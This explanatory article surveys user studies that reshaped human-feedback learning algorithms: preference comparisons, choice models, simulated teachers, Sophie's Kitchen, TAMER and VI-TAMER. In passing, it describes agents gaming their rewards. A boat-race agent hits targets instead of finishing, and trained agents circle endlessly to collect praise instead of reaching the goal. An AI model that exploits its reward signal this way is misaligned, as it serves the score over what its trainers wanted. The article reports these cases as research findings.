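# What user studies have changed in the design of algorithms that learn from people

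## What are these algorithms, and how can a user study change one?

A learning-from-humans algorithm trains an AI system using people's feedback, demonstrations, corrections, comparisons or judgements. Researchers use such methods because for many tasks nobody can write down in code what counts as doing well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. A programmer would have to express "well scrambled" as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough version of that function often produces behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted. A person watching the robot can still judge whether the egg is well scrambled. Developers now use the same family of methods to train language models, the programs behind chatbots.

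Every algorithm that learns from people is based on assumptions about how they teach, and these assumptions can be wrong. Researchers can test them with a user study, in which real participants use or teach a system while the researchers record their behaviour and its results. Sometimes the participants do something the designers had not planned for, and the designers change the algorithm.

### A robot, a cup and a reward function

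Most of these algorithms build on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. For example, a robot might have to learn to fetch a cup from the kitchen. The program that controls the robot is the *agent*. The *state* describes where the robot and the cup are and whether the gripper holds anything. In each state, the agent can take one of several *actions*, such as rolling forward, turning or closing the gripper. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action, such as +10 for handing over the cup, −5 for dropping it and −1 for every step. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward.

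Another number, the *discount factor*, usually written γ and set between 0 and 1, determines how much a late reward counts compared with an immediate one. If γ is 0.9, the agent multiplies a reward by 0.9 for every step of delay, so the +10 for the cup is worth about 5.9 from five steps away and about 1.2 from twenty. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the robot has no reason to set out for the kitchen.

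In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function, which is the source of many problems. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) describes an agent that drove a boat in a race. It could earn points by hitting targets along the track, so it learned to hit targets instead of heading for the finish. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person gives feedback or advice while the agent is still learning. Other algorithms that learn from people collect judgements in batches, or before training begins.

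### Act, respond, update

In all of these methods, the system acts, a person responds, and an update rule uses the response to change the system, which then acts again. Suppose a robot sent to fetch a cup comes back with a bowl. Its owner might press a button marked "bad", push the robot's arm towards the right shelf, or watch two recordings and pick the better one.

Christiano and colleagues ran the loop as three processes at once:

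1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning method adjusts its policy to collect as much *predicted* reward as possible.
2. The program picks pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a person, who marks one as better, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. A neural network that predicts reward adjusts its numbers to fit all the answers so far, and the new predictions go back to the agent.

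The contractors who made the comparisons had only a one- or two-sentence description of each task. They took three to five seconds to compare an average pair, and each experiment required between half an hour and five hours of human time. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward function is hard to write by hand.

The assumption about people is in the update rule. A press of the "bad" button doesn't show whether the owner objects to the bowl, the route or how long the trip took. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe this as the credit assignment problem, in which feedback always arrives after the action and may concern a single moment or everything the agent has done so far. Because the program has no way to check what the owner meant, its designer has to decide beforehand how it will interpret a press. That decision relies on an assumption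 about how people behave, whether or not the designer sees it that way.

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed that many of these theories have the same structure. They proposed treating every piece of feedback as a choice. The designer specifies the set of options the person was choosing from and a "grounding", which maps each option to something the robot could do. The algorithm assumes that people tend to pick options that map to high-reward behaviour.

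The off switch is their best example. Suppose the owner turns the cup robot off as it rolls towards the stairs. The owner could either press the switch, which would make the robot stop where it was, or do nothing, which would let it continue on its path. The robot treats the press as a comparison between the two and learns that stopping is better than continuing towards the stairs. It learns this even if the owner pressed the switch only because the phone was ringing, in which case the conclusion is false. Jeon and colleagues acknowledged that the designer may get the set of options wrong when nobody observes it. Learning from a demonstration requires an even stronger assumption, that the person chose that one movement from all possible movements.

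Researchers still use this model of human feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies it to six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections and demonstrations, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) also uses it.

### The standard formula for comparisons

A choice model is the formula by which an algorithm assumes that a person's answers depend on what the person wants. For a comparison between two behaviours, A and B, the standard one is:

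P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Here R(A) is the total reward of A according to what the person wants, and exp is the exponential function. Suppose the robot brings the cup in both clips but bumps into a table in clip B. If A is worth 3 to the owner and B is worth 2, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so the owner should pick A about 73 times in 100. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Only the gap matters, so clips worth 103 and 102 would also give 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts how often one player beats the other.

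The algorithm uses the formula in reverse to find the rewards that make the owner's answers likely. If the owner picks A in 95 of 100 tries, a reward gap of about 2.9 fits best. In practice, a neural network produces the rewards, and training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the owner's answer. The penalty is larger when the answer is less expected. If the network gave A a probability of 73%, the penalty is 0.31 if the owner picks A and 1.31 if the owner picks B.

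Researchers have adjusted the formula slightly. Jeon and colleagues multiply the gap by a number β that represents how rational the person is. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at very high β the person never picks the worse option. Christiano and colleagues added the assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time, because in the plain formula mistakes vanish as the gap grows, while real raters make them at some constant rate even on easy pairs. This assumption lowers the 73% to 71% and caps the probability of choosing the better option at 95% for any pair.

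The formula assumes that people add up the reward inside the clip and ignore what would have happened after it ended. It also assumes that they do not care whether the good part came early or late and that, apart from random slips, their errors depend only on how close the two options are. These assumptions come from a statistical model for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, not from research on people who teach machines. Other choice models came later, some of them from experiments with participants, but the old one is still in use. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind report on training language models with far fewer human choices, fit their reward model with exactly this formula.

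### Simulated humans

In many experiments on these algorithms, a program called a simulated human judges the clips in place of a person. The simplest kind bases its answers on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues used one alongside their contractors. This "synthetic oracle" immediately chose whichever clip scored higher on the task's reward function, which the learning agent could not see.

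Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) thought such a perfect teacher unrealistic, so for *B-Pref*, a set of standard tests for algorithms that learn from comparisons, they wrote a program that simulates a teacher with faults. If neither clip reaches a minimum reward, the program skips the question. If the two rewards are nearly the same, it answers "equal". Otherwise it draws an answer from the choice formula, with a β for rationality and an optional extra weight on the last moments of the clip, to imitate a teacher who has partly forgotten the beginning. Finally, it flips the answer with some small probability, to imitate a slip. Lee and colleagues switched these faults on one at a time, which gave them six teachers, counting the perfect one.

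Newer simulated humans are trained models. In the experiments of Asghari and colleagues, the "human" is a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large Google language model, and trained on real human choices. It compares pairs of answers from a much smaller model. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to simulate an entire user. The model receives a profile of a real person's goal, constraints and manner, then talks with an AI agent for up to 30 turns, looks at the files the agent has made, and asks for changes or stops.

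The reasons for using simulated users are mostly practical. *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) lists the problems with human participants as expense, time, differences between people, and the difficulty of repeating an experiment. Someone who has already taught one version of an agent comes to the next version practised or bored, whereas a program starts fresh every time. Its designer can also set its accuracy to 90% or 60% and see how that affects the learner. Lee and colleagues add that a simulated human has a known reward function, so researchers can score exactly how well an agent has learned it, which is impossible with a real person.

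Using programs in place of people saves a lot of time. Lee and colleagues averaged their results over ten training runs, so testing one algorithm with six teachers on a single task takes sixty runs. Asghari and colleagues trained their baseline method on 200,000 choices. Even at four seconds per choice, the pace of contractors watching very short clips, a person would need about 220 hours to make them all, and reading two chatbot answers takes longer. In robotics, where each trial may tie up a machine as well as a person, *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the same reason for training first on synthetic feedback. How closely these programs resemble people needs separate evidence.

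### When does a study count as changing a design?

*Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024. Fewer than half of the studies had tested their algorithm on anyone other than their own authors, and only 41% of those that did included non-experts.

Running a study is also different from learning something from it, so it is worth grading the influence a study had:

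1. **Redesign.** The study leads the same team to change the algorithm and try the new version on people. A cycle of this kind is an iterative user study.
2. **Source.** The study supplies a finding on which someone later builds a different algorithm.
3. **Final test.** The study only checks a method that was already finished.

A study counts here as changing a design only if it led to a redesign or was a source for the design. This excludes final tests, which may seem harsh because some are careful work. Muslimani and Taylor, for example, tested a method that gives the learner a head start by labelling a stock of poor behaviour with the lowest possible reward before anyone answers a question. With a simulated teacher, the method improved learning in 23 of 36 comparisons and never did significant harm. Sixteen people then taught simulated pendulum and pole-balancing tasks in trials of an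 hour to an hour and a half, and the method again outperformed the one it was compared with. This is good evidence that the method works with people, at least on two easy tasks, but the study did not change the algorithm. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports another final test. Participants often gave different ratings to behaviours that the task's own reward function scored as similar, but the finished method still learned faster than the methods it was compared with.

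The grading probably misses some influence, because teams try designs on colleagues, find that they fail, and publish only the version that worked. Readers can check what participants did, what the designers changed because of it, and whether anybody then tested the changed version on people. Without that second test, the redesign is better informed than the original, but whether it works better is still a guess.

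### Two early cases

The idea of training machines like animals predates most of this work. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) describes a mobile robot that learned several tasks from well-timed reinforcement. In 2002 Kaplan and colleagues applied clicker training, a technique used by professional animal trainers, to AIBO, a robot dog. In Kaplan and Oudeyer's patent *Training of autonomous robots*, the trainer says "good" whenever the robot gets closer to the wanted behaviour, which prompts it to try similar ones, and pats it on the head when it gets there. The inventors had first tried waiting for the robot to sit down by itself and then saying "sit", but this took too long with many behaviours to name. Their change of method was a small redesign, although the patent mentions no recruited participants.

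Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000), in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, put a program called Cobot into LambdaMOO, a text-based online world, where it could propose a topic, introduce two users to each other or start a word game. Users could reward or punish it, and a hug or a spank counted as a weaker signal. (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi trace the term "interactive reinforcement learning" to slightly later work with a game called Sophie's Kitchen.) In five months Cobot took 63,123 actions and collected 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 users. Its average reward went down, which in reinforcement learning normally means failure. Yet for one especially devoted user Cobot had learned to choose the favourite word game 99% of the time, and that user was also giving less feedback. Isbell and colleagues concluded that people stop giving rewards once they are satisfied, contrary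 to the usual assumption that rewards will keep coming. Although the study had exposed this wrong assumption, they responded by looking for other measures of success and did not change the algorithm's update rule.

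## What did people do when asked to train a simple learning agent?

A few years after the Cobot study, Andrea Thomaz, then a doctoral student at the MIT Media Lab, worked with Guy Hoffman and her supervisor Cynthia Breazeal on a video game in which people trained a simulated cook. They recorded how people trained it, changed the algorithm to suit what they saw, and tested the new versions with more people. Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) drew three changes from the first round: a way for people to give guidance as well as feedback, behaviour that shows what the agent is considering, and a better response to errors.

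### The game and its learning rule

In the game, called Sophie's Kitchen, an agent named Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. It has to bake a cake using flour, eggs, a bowl, a spoon and a tray. It can turn left or right, pick up one object at a time, put it down, or use it on another object. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, with two to seven possible actions in each. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006) gives a correct sequence of 28 actions. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, are disasters, which make the agent lose 1 point and reset the kitchen. The agent loses 0.04 points for every other step that doesn't reach the goal, to encourage short routes.

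Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard kind of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a number, the Q-value, for every action in every state. It is an estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes that action there. After each action, the program corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the old state, a is the action, r is the reward that followed, and s′ is the new state. The "max" term is the Q-value of the best action available in the new state. The learning rate α, which was 0.3, sets how far each experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ was 0.75.

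If all the Q-values start at zero and a player gives Sophie a reward of +1 for picking up the flour, the Q-value of that action rises to 0.3 (ignoring the small cost per step). A second +1 brings it to 0.51. The next time Sophie turns towards the shelf with the flour, the Q-value of turning rises by about 0.11 even if the player gives no reward, because the turn leads to a state where a valuable action is available. Over many trials, value spreads backwards in this way from the finished cake to the first steps.

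Players gave Sophie rewards between +1 and −1 by dragging the mouse, up for a green bar and down for a red one. Sophie kept moving while they did this. Players could also click on an object before dragging, which the instructions described as a way of telling Sophie "this is what I'm talking about". The clicks did not affect Sophie's learning. Thomaz included them to find out what people were trying to communicate.

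Other designers had already let people control an agent's reward signal. According to Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, most of these designers treated a person's reward like any other reward from the environment, and so assumed that the person was judging what the agent had just done.

### What the first 18 players did

Eighteen people from the campus community came to the lab to play. They rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, so they were not complete novices, though the ratings varied a lot. All but one taught Sophie to bake the cake. A software error interrupted four sessions on the first day, so some analyses cover only 13 people.

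Many players used rewards to tell Sophie what to do next. The clearest evidence is that 15 of the 18 players rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf in front of Sophie. The agent had not yet done anything with the object, so the reward makes sense only as a suggestion to pick it up. Eight players aimed fewer than half of their object-specific rewards at the object Sophie had last used.

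The figure of 15 includes anyone who tried this at all. Some players said afterwards that they had not understood what object rewards meant to the agent. The instructions may also have encouraged this behavior, since "this is what I'm talking about" could as easily refer to the next step as to the last one. But other players said in interviews that they had used the clicks to indicate which object Sophie should or shouldn't use next, which fits the game logs.

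The learning rule, Q-learning, could not interpret such a message because it credits each reward to the last action. If Sophie has just turned to the shelf and a player gives the bowl +1 to mean "take this", the value of turning to the shelf goes up by 0.3. The value of picking up the bowl doesn't change, so Sophie is no more likely than before to choose it over the spoon.

The players also gave more praise than punishment. On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive, which can mislead an algorithm that adds rewards up. Thomaz and colleagues first suspected that Sophie was earning more praise by improving, but most players already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before the agent was behaving correctly. They suggested that people might instead have been encouraging Sophie as they would a child or a pupil, or might have given up on punishment because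 Sophie didn't visibly react to it. Several players said they thought praise would work better. The game could also have contributed, because it punished disasters automatically. Players knew this from the instructions, so they had less reason to punish the worst mistakes themselves.

The third finding was that the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training. Because of Cobot, the researchers had expected players to give less feedback as the session went on. The number averaged 0.77 over whole sessions, and by the third quarter many players were giving about one reward per action. In interviews, players said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping. Several described Sophie as learning in stages, which is roughly how Q-learning looks from outside, because an agent that has been wandering about often shows what it has learned only after the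 kitchen resets.

This result is consistent with the one from Cobot, because the settings differed. Cobot's users dropped in over several months and had no task to finish, whereas Sophie's players trained for about half an hour and received more money if the agent did well. Both groups adjusted their feedback to how the learner was doing, which an ordinary reward function never does. This timing suits Q-learning poorly, since it benefits more from early rewards than from late ones. Many of Sophie's players also used object rewards at the start but had stopped by the last quarter of training, having correctly noticed that clicking on an object changed nothing.

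### A separate channel for guidance

The first redesign gave players a separate way to direct the agent's attention to an object, which 15 players had already tried to do. They now did this with the right mouse button, which drew a yellow square around the object. The left button still sent rewards, but these no longer applied to particular objects.

| Step | Original loop | Loop with guidance |
|---|---|---|
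| Before the action | No pause | Wait 1.5 seconds for the player to mark an object |
| Choosing the action | Pick at random among the actions whose Q-values are highest, within a set margin | If the player has marked an object, pick at random among the actions that involve it; otherwise choose as before |
| Acting | Carry out the action, then wait briefly for a reward | The same |
| Learning | Update the Q-value | The same |

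Guidance changes which actions Sophie tries, and therefore which experiences the learning rule uses. The rule stayed the same, and guidance adds nothing to any Q-value.

The yellow square often worked almost like a command. When Sophie faces the full shelf with empty hands, it can turn either way or pick up one of five objects. If the player marks the bowl, only one of these seven actions involves the bowl, so Sophie picks it up. But players couldn't mark the table or the oven, so Sophie still had to learn for itself where to go.

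Thomaz recruited 11 new players to use this version and compared them with 17 people who had trained Sophie with feedback alone, probably the 17 who had succeeded in the first study. In a separate test, Thomaz acted as an expert trainer for twenty agents, ten with guidance and ten without. Thomaz gave every action one reward, positive or negative, and for the agents with guidance also marked the right object at every opportunity. This test used a shorter task that left out the stirring, among other things.

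| Average | Players, feedback only | Players, with guidance | Expert, feedback only | Expert, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials to learn the task | 28.5 | 14.6 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| Actions to learn the task | 816 | 368 | 151.5 | 92.6 |
| Failed trials | 18.9 | 11.8 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Different states visited | 124 | 63 | 43.5 | 25.9 |

With guidance, ordinary players needed about half as many trials and 55% fewer actions. Their agents also spent 72% of their time in states on a reasonably direct route to the cake, compared with 60% without guidance. All these differences were statistically significant.

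It's less clear that guidance caused all of the improvement. Thomaz describes random assignment for the later online experiments but not for this one. The guidance group came after the first group, so different kinds of people may have answered the second invitation. According to the thesis's appendix, the guidance group also read simpler instructions. The new loop also added a pause, which gave players more time to think about what Sophie was doing.

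The removal of object rewards is probably a bigger problem for the comparison. If the feedback-only group did come from the first study, many of its players were sending suggestions that the algorithm recorded as praise for the wrong action. The new version removed the button that had prompted these suggestions, so some of the gain could have come from cleaner feedback, even if the yellow square had no effect. A third group with the pause and the new instructions, but no guidance, would have helped separate these effects.

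The expert test partly addresses this objection, because the same person trained every agent and followed the same rule for giving rewards. Guidance still cut the number of actions by 39%. But the expert had designed the algorithm and knew which version was running. Thomaz presented these sessions as a theoretical best case, yet the ordinary players improved more, by 55%. Their longer task may have left more room to improve, or the other differences between the groups may have inflated their result. Guidance very likely helps, but the 55% is not a reliable estimate of how much.

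The yellow square also gave players no way to warn Sophie away from an object, which some in the first study had wanted to do. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* later addressed this problem with Nexi, a humanoid robot that learned to navigate around people's instructions and reactions. The researchers redesigned TAMER, a method for learning from human feedback, to use feedback on actions the robot intended as well as those it had taken, so that a robot can learn to avoid an accident before having one.

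### Showing the teacher what the agent is considering

If people adapt to the learner, seeing what it is unsure about should help them. In the original game, they could only guess this from Sophie's actions. The second redesign made Sophie look at objects before acting. The program listed the actions with the highest Q-values, again within a set margin, and Sophie looked for one second at the object each action involved. Sophie therefore looked around for several seconds when several actions seemed equally good, and acted sooner when one was clearly best.

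Thomaz put this version online, where more than 75 people played it. To keep the game short, Thomaz removed the bowl and the spoon, so Sophie mixed the cake in the tray. Thomaz randomly assigned players to two groups. Both could give feedback and guidance, but one group trained an ordinary Sophie and the other trained a Sophie that looked at objects first.

Sophie's gaze affected when people gave guidance. The share of guidance given when Sophie had three or more equally good options rose from 36% to 48%, while the share given when it had three or fewer fell from 85% to 79%. Both categories include cases with exactly three options. The share given at moments of high uncertainty, when Sophie had more than three options, rose from 15% to 21%. The shift was modest but in the direction Thomaz had predicted.

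The length of Sophie's pauses could explain some of the difference in timing. With gaze, each extra option added a second of looking, so players had more time to send guidance when Sophie was most uncertain. Without gaze, the wait was always the same length. A player who ignored Sophie's eyes could have produced a similar pattern just by being slow with the mouse. Thomaz's comparison also looked at when players gave guidance, not how quickly the agents learned, so it doesn't establish that the better timing helped the agents learn.

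In a second experiment, Thomaz had 21 people teach Leonardo, an expressive humanoid robot, the names of three coloured buttons and then get it to switch them all on. For some people, the robot followed their pointing with its eyes, nodded, and shrugged when it was confused. For the others, it looked straight ahead unless it was about to act, and didn't show confusion of its own accord. Thomaz analysed 18 sessions, nine of each kind. People took 105 seconds on average in the expressive sessions and 176 seconds in the others, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. They also checked what the robot had learned by asking it to point to a button, on average 1.4 times in the expressive sessions and 6.9 times in the others.

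The gap was much larger in sessions with at least two errors, 112 seconds compared with 293. That comparison is hard to interpret, because the robot's behaviour may have affected how many errors occurred, and splitting nine sessions leaves very few in each group. The drop in checking is more convincing. People could see where the robot was looking and didn't need to ask.

### Praise as encouragement, punishment as a request

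The last two redesigns followed from the two explanations for the surplus of praise. If players were using rewards to encourage Sophie, the algorithm should not have treated every reward as a judgement of an action. Thomaz and colleagues planned a version in which players could send general encouragement ("Doing good Sophie!") separately from feedback on a particular step ("That was good!").

MacQuarrie (2012), summarizing Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 journal article *Teachable robots*, reports that this evened out the numbers of positive and negative rewards, but gives no figures. The result fits the idea that some of the earlier praise had been encouragement, which people could now give separately. It doesn't mean that Sophie learned any faster. Some of the summary's details may also be unreliable. It says guidance reduced the number of actions by 39%, which matches the figure for Thomaz's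 expert sessions, but the figure for ordinary players was 55%.

The other explanation was that punishment seemed to have no effect. In ordinary Q-learning, a negative reward lowers a Q-value just as a positive one raises it, and the player may not see any change until Sophie is next in the same state. Thomaz argued that a person who punishes an action usually means both that it was wrong and that the agent should now correct it.

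In the new version, after a reward below −0.25, the program updated the Q-value as usual and then checked whether Sophie's last action had an opposite. If it did, Sophie performed the opposite next. For example, Sophie put the eggs back down if punished for picking them up, and turned right if punished for turning left. Using one object on another had no opposite, so Sophie couldn't take the flour back out of the mixture.

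Thomaz tested this on 97 online players, randomly assigned to the original loop or the one with undo. The random assignment makes this the best-controlled Sophie experiment that measured learning. The agents with undo failed an average of 4.4 times during training, compared with 6.9 for the others. They reached their first success after 165 actions instead of 209 and visited 42 different states instead of 48. They also needed 12% fewer actions in total to learn the task (224 instead of 256), but players varied so much that this difference could easily be due to chance.

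The main benefit was therefore fewer disasters, which would matter more for a robot that can break than for a cook in a video game. The benefit also depends on actions being easy to reverse, as most are in Sophie's kitchen. MacQuarrie adds that undo helped players feel that Sophie was no longer ignoring their negative rewards. Thomaz compared undo with the original loop and not with the guidance version, so we don't know how much the two would help together. Their benefits may overlap, because a player who can steer Sophie away from a mistake has less need to undo it.

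## Is human feedback a reward to be maximised?

Sophie's learning rule added up a player's rewards over time, which makes sense if the agent should collect as much reward as possible. It makes less sense if the player only meant "yes, that was the right thing to do", because the agent gains nothing by earning the same remark repeatedly. Between 2009 and 2017, researchers redesigned the learning rule several times as they learned more about what people mean by their feedback.

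### Predicting the trainer's judgement

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), in which the agent treats feedback as a judgement of what it has just done. They reasoned that a person who judges an action has already thought about its consequences. For example, someone who sees a Tetris piece land over a hole disapproves at once because the hole will cause trouble later. If feedback already reflects an action's later consequences, an agent that adds up future feedback counts those consequences twice.

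A TAMER agent does three things:

1. It assigns each press of a feedback key to the actions the person could have been reacting to. In one later experiment, these were the actions between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds before the press. In Tetris, where each piece takes a while to fall, all the credit goes to the latest placement.
2. It learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the feedback the person would give for action a in state s. Whenever the prediction differs from the real feedback, the program adjusts it to reduce the error.
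3. It takes the action with the highest prediction.

TAMER's update rule does not use the next state, so it is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a discount factor of 0. If a trainer gives +1 every time the agent turns left, its prediction of the feedback for turning left rises to 1 and stays there. Under Sophie's rule, which has a discount factor of 0.75, an agent that could earn +1 at every step forever would value the first step at 1 / (1 − 0.75), or 4.

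Knox and Stone had people train agents to play Tetris and to solve mountain car, a standard problem in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. The Tetris trainers practised for about ten minutes and then trained for about fifteen. People with no technical background could train agents for both tasks without anyone writing a reward function, and the results suggested that human training can reduce the experience an agent needs. But these experiments tested a finished design. Its assumption about people came from reasoning about how a trainer judges, and nobody had yet compared that assumption with the alternative.

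### Why a far-sighted agent avoids the goal

Knox and Stone later collected the discount factors from other projects in which people trained agents, getting some by email because the papers didn't give them. The designers had all made their agents short-sighted, apparently without noticing that the others were doing the same. Cobot's discount factor was 0.7, a little below Sophie's, whereas it is rarely below 0.9 when a programmer writes the reward function. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted only five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13% of its value.

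In 2012, Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* proposed an explanation based on the surplus of praise that Thomaz and Breazeal had measured. Knox and Stone found the same surplus in their own data. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 45 gave more praise than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more praise even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game.

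Praise causes trouble in any task that ends when the agent reaches a goal, because the rewards end too. Suppose an agent is five steps from the goal and its trainer gives +1 for each step in the right direction. With a discount factor of 0.99, the route is worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.98 + 0.97 + 0.96 = 4.9

Suppose the agent could also walk in a circle. The trainer praises some steps of the circle and punishes others, but a little too mildly, so the average reward is +0.2 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking in the circle forever is worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.99), or 20, so an agent that maximises its total reward will never finish the task. To make the route worth more than the circle, the trainer would have to give about 17 points for the last step. With a discount factor of 1, the value of the circle is infinite and no final reward is large enough. With a discount factor of 0.9, the route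 is worth 4.1 and the circle only 2, so the agent goes to the goal.

Knox and Stone called this the "positive circuits" problem and looked for it in two experiments. In the first, they took models of the feedback that 19 people had given in mountain car and trained new agents to maximise the predicted feedback, using 15 different discount factors. All 19 models led to the worst possible score with a discount factor of 1, and 18 did with 0.99. The failing agents generally collected more predicted praise than the successful ones, and all five that Knox and Stone watched were going round in circles. But the 19 people had trained short-sighted agents and might have given different feedback to a far-sighted one.

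The second experiment dealt with this objection by having people train the far-sighted agents themselves. Knox and Stone recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and analysed the results of 42. Each trained a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Knox and Stone randomly assigned each participant's robot a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The higher the discount factor, the fewer robots learned the route. The groups had only seven to ten people each, but the difference between 0 and 1 was far too large to attribute to chance.

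People tried to adapt. Everyone who trained a robot with a discount factor of 0 gave mostly praise, while most of those with 0.99 or 1 gave mostly punishment. One person in the 0.9 group remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work. But adapting was seldom enough, because in 35 of the 42 feedback models at least one circle still earned more praise than punishment. This included half of the models from people who had mostly punished.

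The first remedy was to keep the agent short-sighted, as TAMER already did. The drawback is that the trainer has to teach every step, because the agent learns what to do in each place but not what the goal is. Knox and Stone also considered making all feedback negative, so that the agent would learn to finish quickly. They rejected this because some tasks can also end in failure, and a car that loses points for every second of a journey could stop losing them by crashing.

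### Sending the agent back to the start

The second remedy kept the high discount factor and removed the end of the task. Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), changed the maze so that, in the robot's calculations, the goal led straight back to the start. In the example above, an agent that earns +1 per step on the way to the goal can now start again and keep earning. This is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99), or 100, compared with 20 for the circle. A generally generous trainer is no longer a problem either, since adding the same amount to every reward raises the value of every plan equally.

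To test this, they needed a robot that was good at maximising its reward. Otherwise, they couldn't have told whether a failure came from the reward or from poor planning. Their algorithm, VI-TAMER, combines TAMER's model of feedback with value iteration, a standard planning method. Three processes run at once:

- The TAMER part keeps updating R̂(s, a), its prediction of the person's feedback.
- Every 20 milliseconds, the planner goes through all 30 squares and recalculates the value of each: V(s) ← max over a of [R̂(s, a) + γV(s′)]. Here s′ is the square that action a leads to.
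- Every 0.8 seconds, the robot takes the action with the highest R̂(s, a) + γV(s′).

The planner therefore recalculates its plan for the whole maze about 40 times between moves, which keeps the plan close to the best one for the latest feedback. It can do this only because it has a model of where every action leads.

With 107 new participants, high discount factors no longer led to failure. Robots with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 did about equally well, and those with 0.99 had the highest success rate. Only robots with a discount factor of 1 seemed to do worse, as expected in a task that never ends.

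The far-sighted robots had also learned more about the task. Knox and Stone took the robots that had learned the route and started them from each of ten squares off it. Of the 19 with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 found the water from every square. When they blocked the route just before the water, 9 of the 19 found a way round, compared with 1 of 14 with a discount factor of 0.9 and none with a lower one. This suggests that the far-sighted robots had learned where the water was, while the others had mostly learned a series of turns. Some of the difference on the first test could be due to experience, because robots with different discount factors may have explored different parts of the maze during training.

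The remedy worked less well when the planner couldn't recalculate the value of every state. Most real tasks have far too many states for that, so practical algorithms mainly update the states near the agent. Knox and Stone gave some of their next 59 participants a robot with a planner of this kind. It needed a median of 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. The surplus of praise gave places where the robot had received it a positive value, while places the planner hadn't evaluated had a value of zero, so the robot tended to stay where it was even though the task no longer ended.

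Another 59 people trained robots in a maze where a pit was closer to the start than the water. VI-TAMER again did much better when the task continued after the goal. When the task ended at the goal, the weaker planner did better than VI-TAMER, probably because it was worse at finding the circular paths that accumulated reward. A weaker planner can be more useful when the objective is wrong.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, brought these five experiments together and added a sixth, in which the mountain car task continued after the agent reached the goal. The agents did better at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, but still did very badly above 0.9. Knox and Stone recommended short-sighted learning for practical use and left far-sighted learning to further research.

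This work is a good example of an iterative user study, although every live test used almost the same small maze.

### Praise as a message

These experiments showed that maximising people's feedback can go wrong, but not what people intend when they give it. Ho, in *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, compared two possibilities: that people use rewards as incentives, or that they use them to tell the learner which actions are correct.

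Ho asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without walking through the garden. Each person saw 24 dogs take one step each and responded on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. Ho then added up the responses along a loop that followed the path for three steps and returned to its start through the garden. For 36 of the 39 people, the loop earned more reward than punishment, so a dog that maximised its total reward would have kept walking the loop.

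When Ho asked the participants directly, 92% said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. They created the loop anyway, which suggests that they expected the dog to understand a reward as "correct" and a punishment as "incorrect".

This explanation fits only some participants well. Seventeen people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as it predicts. Another 17 rewarded any step that landed on the path, even if the dog was walking away from the house. Making the task continue wouldn't solve the problem for this group, because a dog could earn about as much reward by pacing up and down the path as by going home.

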